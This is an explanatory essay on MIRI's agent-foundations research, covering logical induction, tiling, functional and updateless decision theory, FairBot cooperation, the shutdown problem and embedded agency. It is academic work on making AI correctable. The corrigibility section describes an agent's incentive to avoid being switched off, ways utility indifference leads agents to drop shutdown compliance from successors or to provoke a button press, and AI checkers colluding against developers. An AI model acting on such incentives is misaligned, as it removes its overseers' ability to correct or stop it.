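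With such an oracle, agents can form accurate beliefs about a world that contains agents like themselves, and their best choices form the equilibria of ordinary game theory. But no real computer can serve as the oracle. The oracle also makes the problem of trust too easy, because an agent can use it to predict what its successor will do, while the tiling problem was supposed to concern successors that an agent cannot predict in detail.

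### Logical induction

A more realistic model had to describe reasoners that have not yet worked out the consequences of what they know. MIRI researchers published a computable model of this kind in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper begins with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because we haven't seen its input, and observing the input settles that uncertainty. We may also be unsure because we haven't had time to work out what the program does, which we can settle by thought alone.

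Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about questions that thought alone could settle. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. In the logician's sense of "implies", any statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that this digit is a 7, and an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

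Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on a given day means that the reasoner gives the statement a 75 percent probability. Meanwhile, a deductive process slowly establishes which statements are true, like mathematicians filing machine-checked proofs.

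Traders look for mistakes in the prices. An efficient trader is one that can compute its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. Each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of true and false that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market.

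For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears. After that it gains 50 cents every day forever, so the market fails the criterion.

The same idea gives a price for claims about distant digits of π. Take a long series of claims that particular digits are 7s, all too far out for anyone to compute in time, and assume that no efficient method predicts them better than chance. If the market price is about 15 cents a share, a trader can sell shares and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. It limits its risk by staking a small fraction of its money at a time and waiting for earlier claims to be settled. If the price is 6 cents, a trader can buy shares and make an average of 4 cents on each. Such profits disappear only near 10 cents, so prices must approach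 10 cents as the series continues. Once the deductive process has computed a digit, the price of that claim moves towards $1 or zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion by constructing one. The algorithm works through a list that includes every efficient trader, admitting one more each day. It limits what each trader can lose and combines them into a single fund that gives later traders less weight. It then searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true, so the fund's total gain stays below $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the fund could too, so no trader can.

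Suitable prices exist because traders must change their orders continuously as prices change. Otherwise a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and would profit at any price. With continuous trading, the price settles extremely close to 50 cents.

### What the theorem establishes about self-trust

"Logical Induction" lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to satisfy only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation in practice. They proved that ten more follow, including calibration and consistency in the limit. They took this as evidence that their criterion of resistance to exploitation captures part of good reasoning about mathematics. It is good evidence, because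 nobody had built the ten properties in separately.

A reasoner that meets the criterion, called a logical inductor, can therefore become confident in a statement before it has been proved. If a simple program generates a series of provable statements, a logical inductor learns to give them high probability however long their proofs are. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking results that Srinivasa Ramanujan stated without proof. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones long before he could verify them.

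It treats its own axioms similarly. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, learns to expect that a search of any specified length for a contradiction in those axioms will fail. But it never becomes certain that the axioms contain no contradiction at all. Its confidence comes from experience rather than proof, so it doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

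The self-trust theorem concerns the reasoner's own later beliefs. Roughly, it states

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If a logical inductor assumes that it will later give φ a probability above 95 percent, it assigns φ a probability of at least about 95 percent, even if its current probability for φ is low. Paradoxical sentences are a sensible exception. Suppose φ is the claim that the inductor will later give φ a probability below 50 percent. If that later probability is exactly 50 percent, φ is false, so on that assumption the inductor gives φ a probability near zero rather than 50 percent.

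*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, describes this as strong trust in the reasoner's own reasoning process. The theorem is narrower than that phrase may suggest. It holds only approximately, with errors that vanish over time, and only for series of statements that an efficient program can write down. It also covers only beliefs. A logical inductor expects its later probabilities to be good, but it has no goals and does not decide whether to build anything.

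The algorithm has other limits. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), called it "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues considered their account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They did not specify its running time, which depends on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices. The algorithm also cannot choose which questions to work on, so it can't focus on the claims that matter for a decision.

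It also cannot come with a useful general deadline. Suppose that a program could name, for each provable statement and each threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the statement's price would always stay above that threshold. One could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is still too low after a deadline. One of the searches would always succeed, because the prices of unprovable statements settle below $1. But no algorithm can decide provability in general, so no such program exists for any logical inductor.

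In 2018 MIRI regarded logical induction as an interesting hint at how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works, but not as a full answer.

### Tiling since 2018

Soares also wrote in the 2018 research update that, while working mainly on MIRI's new research directions, he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem". He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", and that he was not putting much time into writing papers.

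The institute clearly thought the result was important. In its fundraising appeal that autumn, MIRI (2018) listed some recent public work on agent foundations and called it relatively small compared with two forthcoming papers. One was Soares's paper on tiling. The other, on inner alignment, appeared in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. No published version of the tiling paper appears to be available. In 2025 Demski and colleagues still described Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason logically, and referred readers to the 2013 paper for details. Soares may well have solved the problem, but other researchers can't check the solution or build on it without seeing it.

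Logical induction seemed to offer another route, because its self-trust theorem already covered beliefs, but this also proved difficult. LessWrong's topic page includes two posts from about 2018, one on tiling with probabilities and another, with a title ending in "Why it's Hard", on tiling with logical inductors.

Demski and colleagues returned to the problem in March 2025 with agents that maximise expected utility and do not rely on proofs. They used updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. They proved a tiling theorem for each of the theory's two main versions, and knew of no earlier published tiling theorem for the theory.

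In one version, called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a complete policy, meaning an action for every situation it might face. The theorem assumes that the agent's rewards depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The agent does equally well with either, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short, and Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with it. An agent that settles everything in one calculation does not have to trust a later version of itself, and no realistic agent could plan this way.

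The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, so the agent has to reason about choices it will make elsewhere and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that it is now choosing for the second time, and asks again. The agent can tell the two occasions apart, so it chooses an action for each separately. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is probably red, it presses red. An agent with this weakness has a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, so UDT 1.0 does not tile.

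Demski and colleagues therefore assumed that no such coordination failures occur, and proved that UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They objected to their own theorem because the agent's self-trust rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then used more limited assumptions, such as that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. They called the results mathematical sketches and wrote that tiling theorems had a long way to go before offering significant practical advice.

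### Whether any result was an anomaly

The problems had reached very different stages.

| Problem | Status | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-based trust in a successor that uses the same theory | Shown impossible under stated assumptions | The theory is sound, and the parent cannot predict the successor's actions |
| Proof-based trust in a successor that uses a weaker theory | Solved | The trust runs out after a fixed number of rewrites |
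| A satisfactory decision rule for proof-based tiling agents | Open in the published literature | MIRI announced a solution in 2018 without details |
| Probabilities for statements about those same probabilities | Solved | No program can compute the function |
| Accurate beliefs about equally powerful agents | Solved | The agents need an oracle that nobody can build |
| Probabilities for mathematical claims | Partly solved | Logical induction has no useful general deadlines and runs inefficiently |
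| Trust in one's own later beliefs | Partly solved | The theorem is approximate and does not cover actions |
| Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility | Partly solved | Demski and colleagues rely on assumptions that they find unsatisfying |
| Choosing which mathematical questions to think about | Open | Logical induction does not address it |

The logical uncertainty work also ran into an impossibility result. Haim Gaifman had proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a generalisation should become certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can satisfy this requirement and also produce beliefs that are consistent in the limit, so they gave up the requirement.

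An impossibility theorem could be an anomaly in Kuhn's sense if it defeated something the researchers had expected to achieve. The dates count against this for both main candidates. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013, and the 2014 agenda listed trust in successors among its open problems. Will Sawin and Abram Demski also published a closely related impossibility result about Gaifman's requirement in 2013. These results helped define what the programme was trying to do, so they cannot show that the researchers' expectations later failed.

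The procrastination paradox is closer to an anomaly, because a construction that seemed to avoid the Löbian obstacle turned out to allow a different failure. But it also dates from 2013, and MIRI's researchers responded by looking for other constructions, which is how scientists normally treat a puzzle in Kuhn's account.

Within about three years, researchers tried descending theories, parametric polymorphism, a probabilistic substitute for truth, reflective oracles and logical induction. These approaches mostly did not compete. They answered different questions, and the later ones removed limitations of the earlier ones, as when logical induction replaced an uncomputable function with an algorithm. Their number is therefore weak evidence of the kind of crisis Kuhn described, in which a paradigm breaks up into competing versions, each with partial success.

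There is also some evidence that the researchers were confident at the time. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled in MIRI's 2018 update that the group "got all excited about Logical Induction" and tried to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. People who had lost faith in their methods would be unlikely to worry that a theorem was too powerful to publish. But after 2016, the published work on tiling advanced slowly and still rested on assumptions that the researchers themselves disliked. Tiling is a long-standing unsolved puzzle, and slow progress on it could have discouraged people without contradicting anything they had been led to expect.

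## The technical record: decisions, shutdown and agents inside their world

An agent that can trust its own reasoning still needs a rule for choosing actions, and its designers need a way to stop it if they gave it the wrong goal. The 2014 agenda listed these problems under decision theory and error tolerance. Work on them produced a surprising theorem and several problems that are still open a decade later.

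### What the new decision theories were meant to fix

Philosophers had two main theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that would cause the best results, and evidential decision theory tells it to choose the act that would be the best news. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already prepared the closed box and left. She put $1,000,000 in it if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

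A causal reasoner takes both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is in them, and averages $11,000. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box and averages $990,000. But evidential reasoning does badly in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential reasoner there would avoid smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion, and so would give up the pleasure without lowering the risk of cancer.

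*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a single rule that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results. An accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function, so its prediction matches the agent's choice. In the same way, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. The lesion does not depend on the function's output, so the agent can smoke.

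The standard defence of causal theory is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that a causal reasoner would choose to bind itself in advance to take one box, but would refuse to bind itself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. This is a good argument that the two cases differ by causal theory's own standards, but it doesn't settle what to do once the boxes are full.

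Blackmail raises the same issue. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes a potential blackmail victim. If people knew he would expose any blackmailer, even though that would hurt him more than paying, nobody would blackmail him. The dispute is about whether to judge his refusal by its results once he has been threatened, or by the results of being someone who refuses.

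Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, was an earlier attempt with similar aims. In one case it deals with, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that updates on the result has no reason to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss, so its later choices always match its earlier plan. The theory was also meant to handle cases where an agent has several identical copies and cannot tell which copy it is.

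### Cooperation by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect when they play only once.

The prediction can fail when the players are programs that read each other's source code. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate, and no other program can exploit them. But adding a comment to one copy's code would end the cooperation.

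*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, studied a less fragile program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do, and φ is true. Peano arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves φ. Löb's theorem makes cooperation possible here, though it also stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successor.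 The argument still works if the programs use different languages or somewhat different formal systems. Vladimir Slepnev had proved the result earlier in an unpublished draft.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues corrected this weakness with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

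No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues found further obstacles to defining a best program even within the narrower class that includes FairBot and PrudentBot. They concluded from their theorems that a better approach to decision theory was possible but not yet practical.

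These programs search through proofs of unlimited length, which no computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) deals with versions that stop after searching proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough. The two programs need not be identical or have the same limit. Most people expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, without giving hints, what FairBot does against itself, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

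The theorem doesn't specify how large *k* has to be. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) still lists this as an open problem and asks for an explicit threshold in one proof system.

Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell collected other open problems in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). One was what happens when bounded FairBot, called DupocBot there, plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved this problem for a proof system they specified in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must play opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

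Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. They also studied cooperation for a different reason, which was that AI systems used to check one another might cooperate against their developers. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation increased when the programs could learn more about each other.

Cooperation by proof was a success, but FairBot avoids the hardest part of decision theory, which is comparing what would happen if it cooperated with what would happen if it defected. It follows a fixed rule about its opponent instead. A general goal-directed agent has to make such comparisons.

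### Choosing between $5 and $10

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) described a simple case in which the comparison goes wrong. An agent that wants as much money as possible may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and how its world works, and it searches for proofs about what it will get from each choice. If it proves that $5 leads to more money than $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

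An agent that searches long enough takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
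4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's formal system can verify this reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what it was worth. Ordinary probabilities don't help either, because an agent that is certain to take the $5 gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, and calculating the expected value of that choice means dividing zero by zero.

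The agent needs a way to reason about logical counterfactuals, or what would have happened if a program had returned an output that it provably does not return. Functional decision theory also depends on them, because an agent using it must consider what would follow if a fixed function had a different output. In Newcomb's problem, people can easily see that the prediction should change with the choice while the rest of arithmetic stays the same. A program would need a general rule for deciding which mathematical facts to hold fixed, and agent-foundations researchers had not found a satisfactory one.

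Dai listed this among seven unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), where "UDT" stands for updateless decision theory. The full list follows.

- People seem to care specially about themselves. Such values change with a person's point of view, and the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that agents don't have them.
- Agents may race to commit themselves before their rivals do, even at the cost of thinking less. It is also unclear how an agent could be updateless about mathematics.
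- The theory turns rival methods of reasoning about one's own place in the world into different preferences, without explaining where those preferences come from.
- A few causal reasoners can do better than the updateless agents around them.
- Games between updateless agents are more confusing in general than games between causal reasoners.
- The theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people cannot do.
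- Nobody has a definition of logical conditionals or counterfactuals that is known to lead to reasonable decisions.

The payoffs above easily reproduce the causal reasoners' success. Suppose 90 percent of a large population are updateless agents and 10 percent are causal reasoners, and nobody can tell them apart. The updateless agents expect all agents like them to make the same choice, so they cooperate and average 1.8. The causal reasoners defect and average 2.8. The updateless agents have not obviously made a mistake, because if they had all defected, they would have averaged only 1. But the causal reasoners have no reason to adopt the supposedly better theory.

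Being updateless about mathematics is hard for another reason. If the coin in Dai's kind of case is replaced with a distant digit of π, with "tails" meaning that the digit is odd, an updateless agent should choose as it would have before computing the digit. But every agent has to do some mathematics to choose at all, and there is no obvious rule for which of its results to set aside. The online post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on the apparent impossibility of one form of updatelessness about mathematics, which is weaker than a proof that every form must fail.

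Dai wrote that he knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven problems and was no longer sure whether updateless theory was even on the right track. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory. He was expressing a loss of confidence in the theory, not only complaining about lack of time. He has also said that the theory looked more like a clear advance early on, when it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody yet knew how long the others would stay open.

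### The shutdown problem

Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can achieve more if it keeps running. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to design an agent without that reason. They used a small model in which the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They did not expect anyone to install literal buttons in this way, but they thought the model showed the general difficulty in miniature. They set five requirements:

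1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They rejected two simple answers. Penalising deception would give an agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of deception had missed. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Making the agent uncertain about its goal would not be enough either. An agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

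The most promising proposal, in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), was to correct an agent's utility so that it expects the same amount whether or not anybody presses its shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. With a 50 percent chance of a press, it expects 6. If it could prevent the press by giving up 1 unit of utility, it would expect 9, so it would do so. Adding a correction of 10 − 2 = 8 whenever somebody presses the button removes this incentive, because the agent then expects 10 either way and preventing the press would leave it with 9. With a correction of 12, the agent would expect 14 from being shut down, and might behave badly on purpose to make its programmers press the button.

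In general, for each first action *a*, the correction is

f(*a*) = E[normal utility | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown utility | press, *a*]

where E means the expected value. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this correction shuts down on command and will not pay anything just to change the chance of a press. They also found that the correction fails in two ways, both of which follow from its being recalculated for each action.

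Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. If the software obeys the shutdown button, the agent's prospects are 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if someone does, as before. Leaving that feature out saves a little work and raises the first figure to 10.1, but the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which lowers the second figure to −100. The correction adds 110.1 to the second figure, so the agent expects 10.1 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent would do this however small the saving and however great the harm after a shutdown, so it violates the fourth requirement.

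The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it an incentive to cause a press. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected utility without a press is 10. The correction gives it 10 after a press as well. It therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button could prevent the coin from landing tails.

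Soares and colleagues thought a better account of counterfactuals might fix the coin case. They considered the machinery case harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also saw a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements, since they could not say how much of its normal goal an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. An agent that had to preserve this behaviour at all costs might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Even the meaning of "shut down" was unclear for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

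They called the problem "wide-open" and thought the eventual theory of corrigibility would quite likely look nothing like their own framework, so their negative results didn't contradict any expectation they had recorded.

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong adapted the indifference method to agents that learn over many steps, and showed that some standard learning algorithms already tolerate interruption or need only small changes to do so. Other work confirmed that indifference removes an agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but gives it no reason to maintain equipment it needs only during a shutdown.

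Soares and colleagues had suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, and some later proposals go partly in that direction. In one, the agent can prefer one outcome to another if it runs for the same length of time in both, but it has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. It would then have no reason to use resources to change when it shuts down.

Nayebi (2026) again defined corrigibility by the five requirements from 2015. He argued that corrigibility is a more neutral target than human values, because designers can aim for it without first specifying everything people care about. The continued use of these requirements suggests that they described the problem well, but no design is yet generally accepted as a solution.

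### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* first appeared online in 2018 and reorganised MIRI's open problems around the idea that an agent is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrated this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller, sees only through the screen, and can hold entirely in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same materials, and able to alter herself.

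Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is a good model of Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. But no program can compute AIXI, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei.

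"Embedded Agency" divides the problem of understanding Emmy, an agent who is part of the world she acts in, into four parts. Decision theory concerns what it means for her to choose when her choice is just another fact about the world. Embedded world-models concern how she can learn about a world too large for her to represent exactly. Robust delegation covers trust in more intelligent successors, learning human values, and corrigibility. Subsystem alignment concerns how she can avoid creating parts that work against her. For example, if she wants to save the world and builds an assistant that only tries to make money, it may propose plans that look merely profitable but destroy the world. She might also create such an assistant by accident while searching for something that performs well.

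The first three parts of *Embedded Agency* contain nearly everything in the 2014 agenda. The fourth, subsystem alignment, was the main addition. *Embedded Agency* did not claim to solve any of the four problems, and three new mathematical frameworks soon followed.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) dealt with the boundary between an agent and its environment. Standard models take that boundary as given, along with fixed channels for observation and action. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each way the agent could be, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Suppose it may rain, and a person may carry an umbrella or leave it at home. If she can look outside first, the table has an extra row for "carry it only if it rains". The table therefore represents her ability to observe the rain without a separate observation channel.

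The same set of possible worlds can have many such tables. In one, the agent might be a company, while in another it might be a single employee, with her colleagues as part of the environment. According to MIRI (2020), the work focused on defining subagents and sequences in time. Sequence in time causes problems in decision theory when an agent can base its choices on predictions or proofs about its own actions. The framework makes both notions precise, but it does not specify which action the agent should choose.

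Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism (2020) addressed learning in a world that is too large to model. Ordinary Bayesian learning has good guarantees if one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true, but Emmy cannot expect that. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. In simplified form, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution. Suppose an agent knows only that a bet pays $10 with a probability between 30 and 60 percent. It values the bet at $3, the expected payout at 30 percent, so it would rather have a certain $4.

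MIRI considered the framework interesting because it seemed to apply to many problems, including decision theory and reasoning about mathematics. But in an extension of the framework to agents that are part of the physical world, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, even if the computation simulates suffering. Kosoy has called this a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the theory to human values.

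Garrabrant's finite factored sets (2021) offered a way to infer which variables came first in time. Established methods for inferring causes from statistics start with a list of variables a researcher has chosen. If only two correlated variables are available, these methods cannot be used to determine which came first. Garrabrant allowed new variables built from the old ones. Suppose an original bit is 1 with a probability of 70 percent, and a copying machine makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. The third variable is whether the two bits differ. They differ 10 percent of the time whether the original is 0 or 1, but about 5 percent of the time when the copy is 1 and about 21 percent of the time when it is 0. The mistakes are independent of the original but not of the copy, which is evidence that the original came first.

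The formal theory "factors" a set of possible worlds into independent features, as a set of two-digit codes can be split into a first and a second digit. A variable's history is the smallest group of features that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. Here the original's history contains only the original, while the copy's also contains the copying mistake. The main theorem relates these histories to statistical independence, but it covers only finite sets, and applying it to agents that reason about themselves is a further problem.

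### New frameworks as crisis or as progress

The problems in this part of the programme had reached the following stages.

| Problem | Status | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unexploitable cooperation between differently written programs | Solved | The programs can read each other's code and search proofs without limit |
| The same with a limit on proof length | Solved for large limits | Levine lists the necessary size as open |
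| A program that does best against every opponent | Shown impossible | Opponents may punish any feature of a program's code |
| Logical counterfactuals | Open | Functional decision theory depends on them |
| Being updateless about mathematics | Open | One form appears impossible |
| Removing the incentive to pay to change the chance of shutdown | Solved in a simple model | Utility indifference creates other bad incentives |
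| Making successors obey shutdown through utility indifference | Shown impossible | The result covers the version that Soares and colleagues analysed |
| All five shutdown requirements together | Open | Two of the requirements may conflict |
| An agent without a fixed boundary | Partly solved | Cartesian frames describe such agents but do not guide their choices |
| Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true | Partly solved | Infra-Bayesianism has an unwelcome consequence for physical agents |
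| Inferring the order of events from abstract variables | Partly solved | Finite factored sets cover only finite cases |
| Avoiding subsystems with conflicting goals | Open | *Embedded Agency* stated the problem without solving it |

In about three years, researchers restated the whole subject and proposed three new frameworks. This could be a symptom of crisis, since in Kuhn's account crises produce many competing versions of a theory. Some researchers were also questioning basic concepts. Demski chose "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" as a highlight of his work in 2020, and told MIRI that it reflected an important shift in perspective. The old problems remained. Demski and Garrabrant listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem in 2018, and Dai still listed them in 2023.

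The details fit the ordinary growth of a young theory better than a crisis. Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets answer different questions, so a researcher can accept all three, whereas rival versions of the phlogiston theory all tried to explain burning, and a chemist had to choose between them. The three frameworks also built on earlier work. Cartesian frames, for example, developed the notion of a subagent from *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant has said he wrote *Embedded Agency* by starting from MIRI's existing research and trying to explain why anyone should be interested in it.

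In 2020 MIRI called Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of the year. It explained that research often stalls because people think about a problem in the wrong terms or lack a simple formalism in which to test their intuitions. MIRI had reason to praise its own results, but it also admitted in the same document that its main private programme had largely failed.

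New frameworks do not by themselves show progress, because inventing a vocabulary can be easier than solving a problem that others have already stated. Of the three frameworks, infra-Bayesianism has the strongest claim to have solved such a problem, since *Embedded Agency* had described the difficulty of learning when none of the agent's hypotheses is true two years before infra-Bayesianism appeared. None of the three produced an accepted theory of logical counterfactuals or a corrigible agent.

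Dai's doubts are better evidence of a crisis than the number of frameworks is. He had proposed a central idea that seemed to solve several problems at once, and he came to question it after the remaining problems had gone unsolved for years. But he published these doubts in 2023, when most alignment researchers were already doing prosaic work, and he was explaining only his own change of direction.

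## How reviewers and researchers judged the pace of progress

Seven years before Dai's insider retrospective, outsiders examined the programme while Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. The funder found the research so hard to evaluate that it organised an extensive review and published most of what the reviewers wrote.

### The 2016 review

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to learn whether further hires would contribute much, and partly because Christiano, one of the funder's advisers, might have collaborated on older work. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned systems that reason about themselves.

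Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

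Open Philanthropy assessed how relevant the agenda was to reducing risks from advanced AI and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Reviewers mostly found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing those risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of relevance "particularly tentative" and still gave MIRI a smaller grant than it had considered.

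The individual reviews vary more than this summary suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers three of the papers. In one of them, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built software for reasoning about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. Greater depth requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The reviewer called the results an important milestone but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program.

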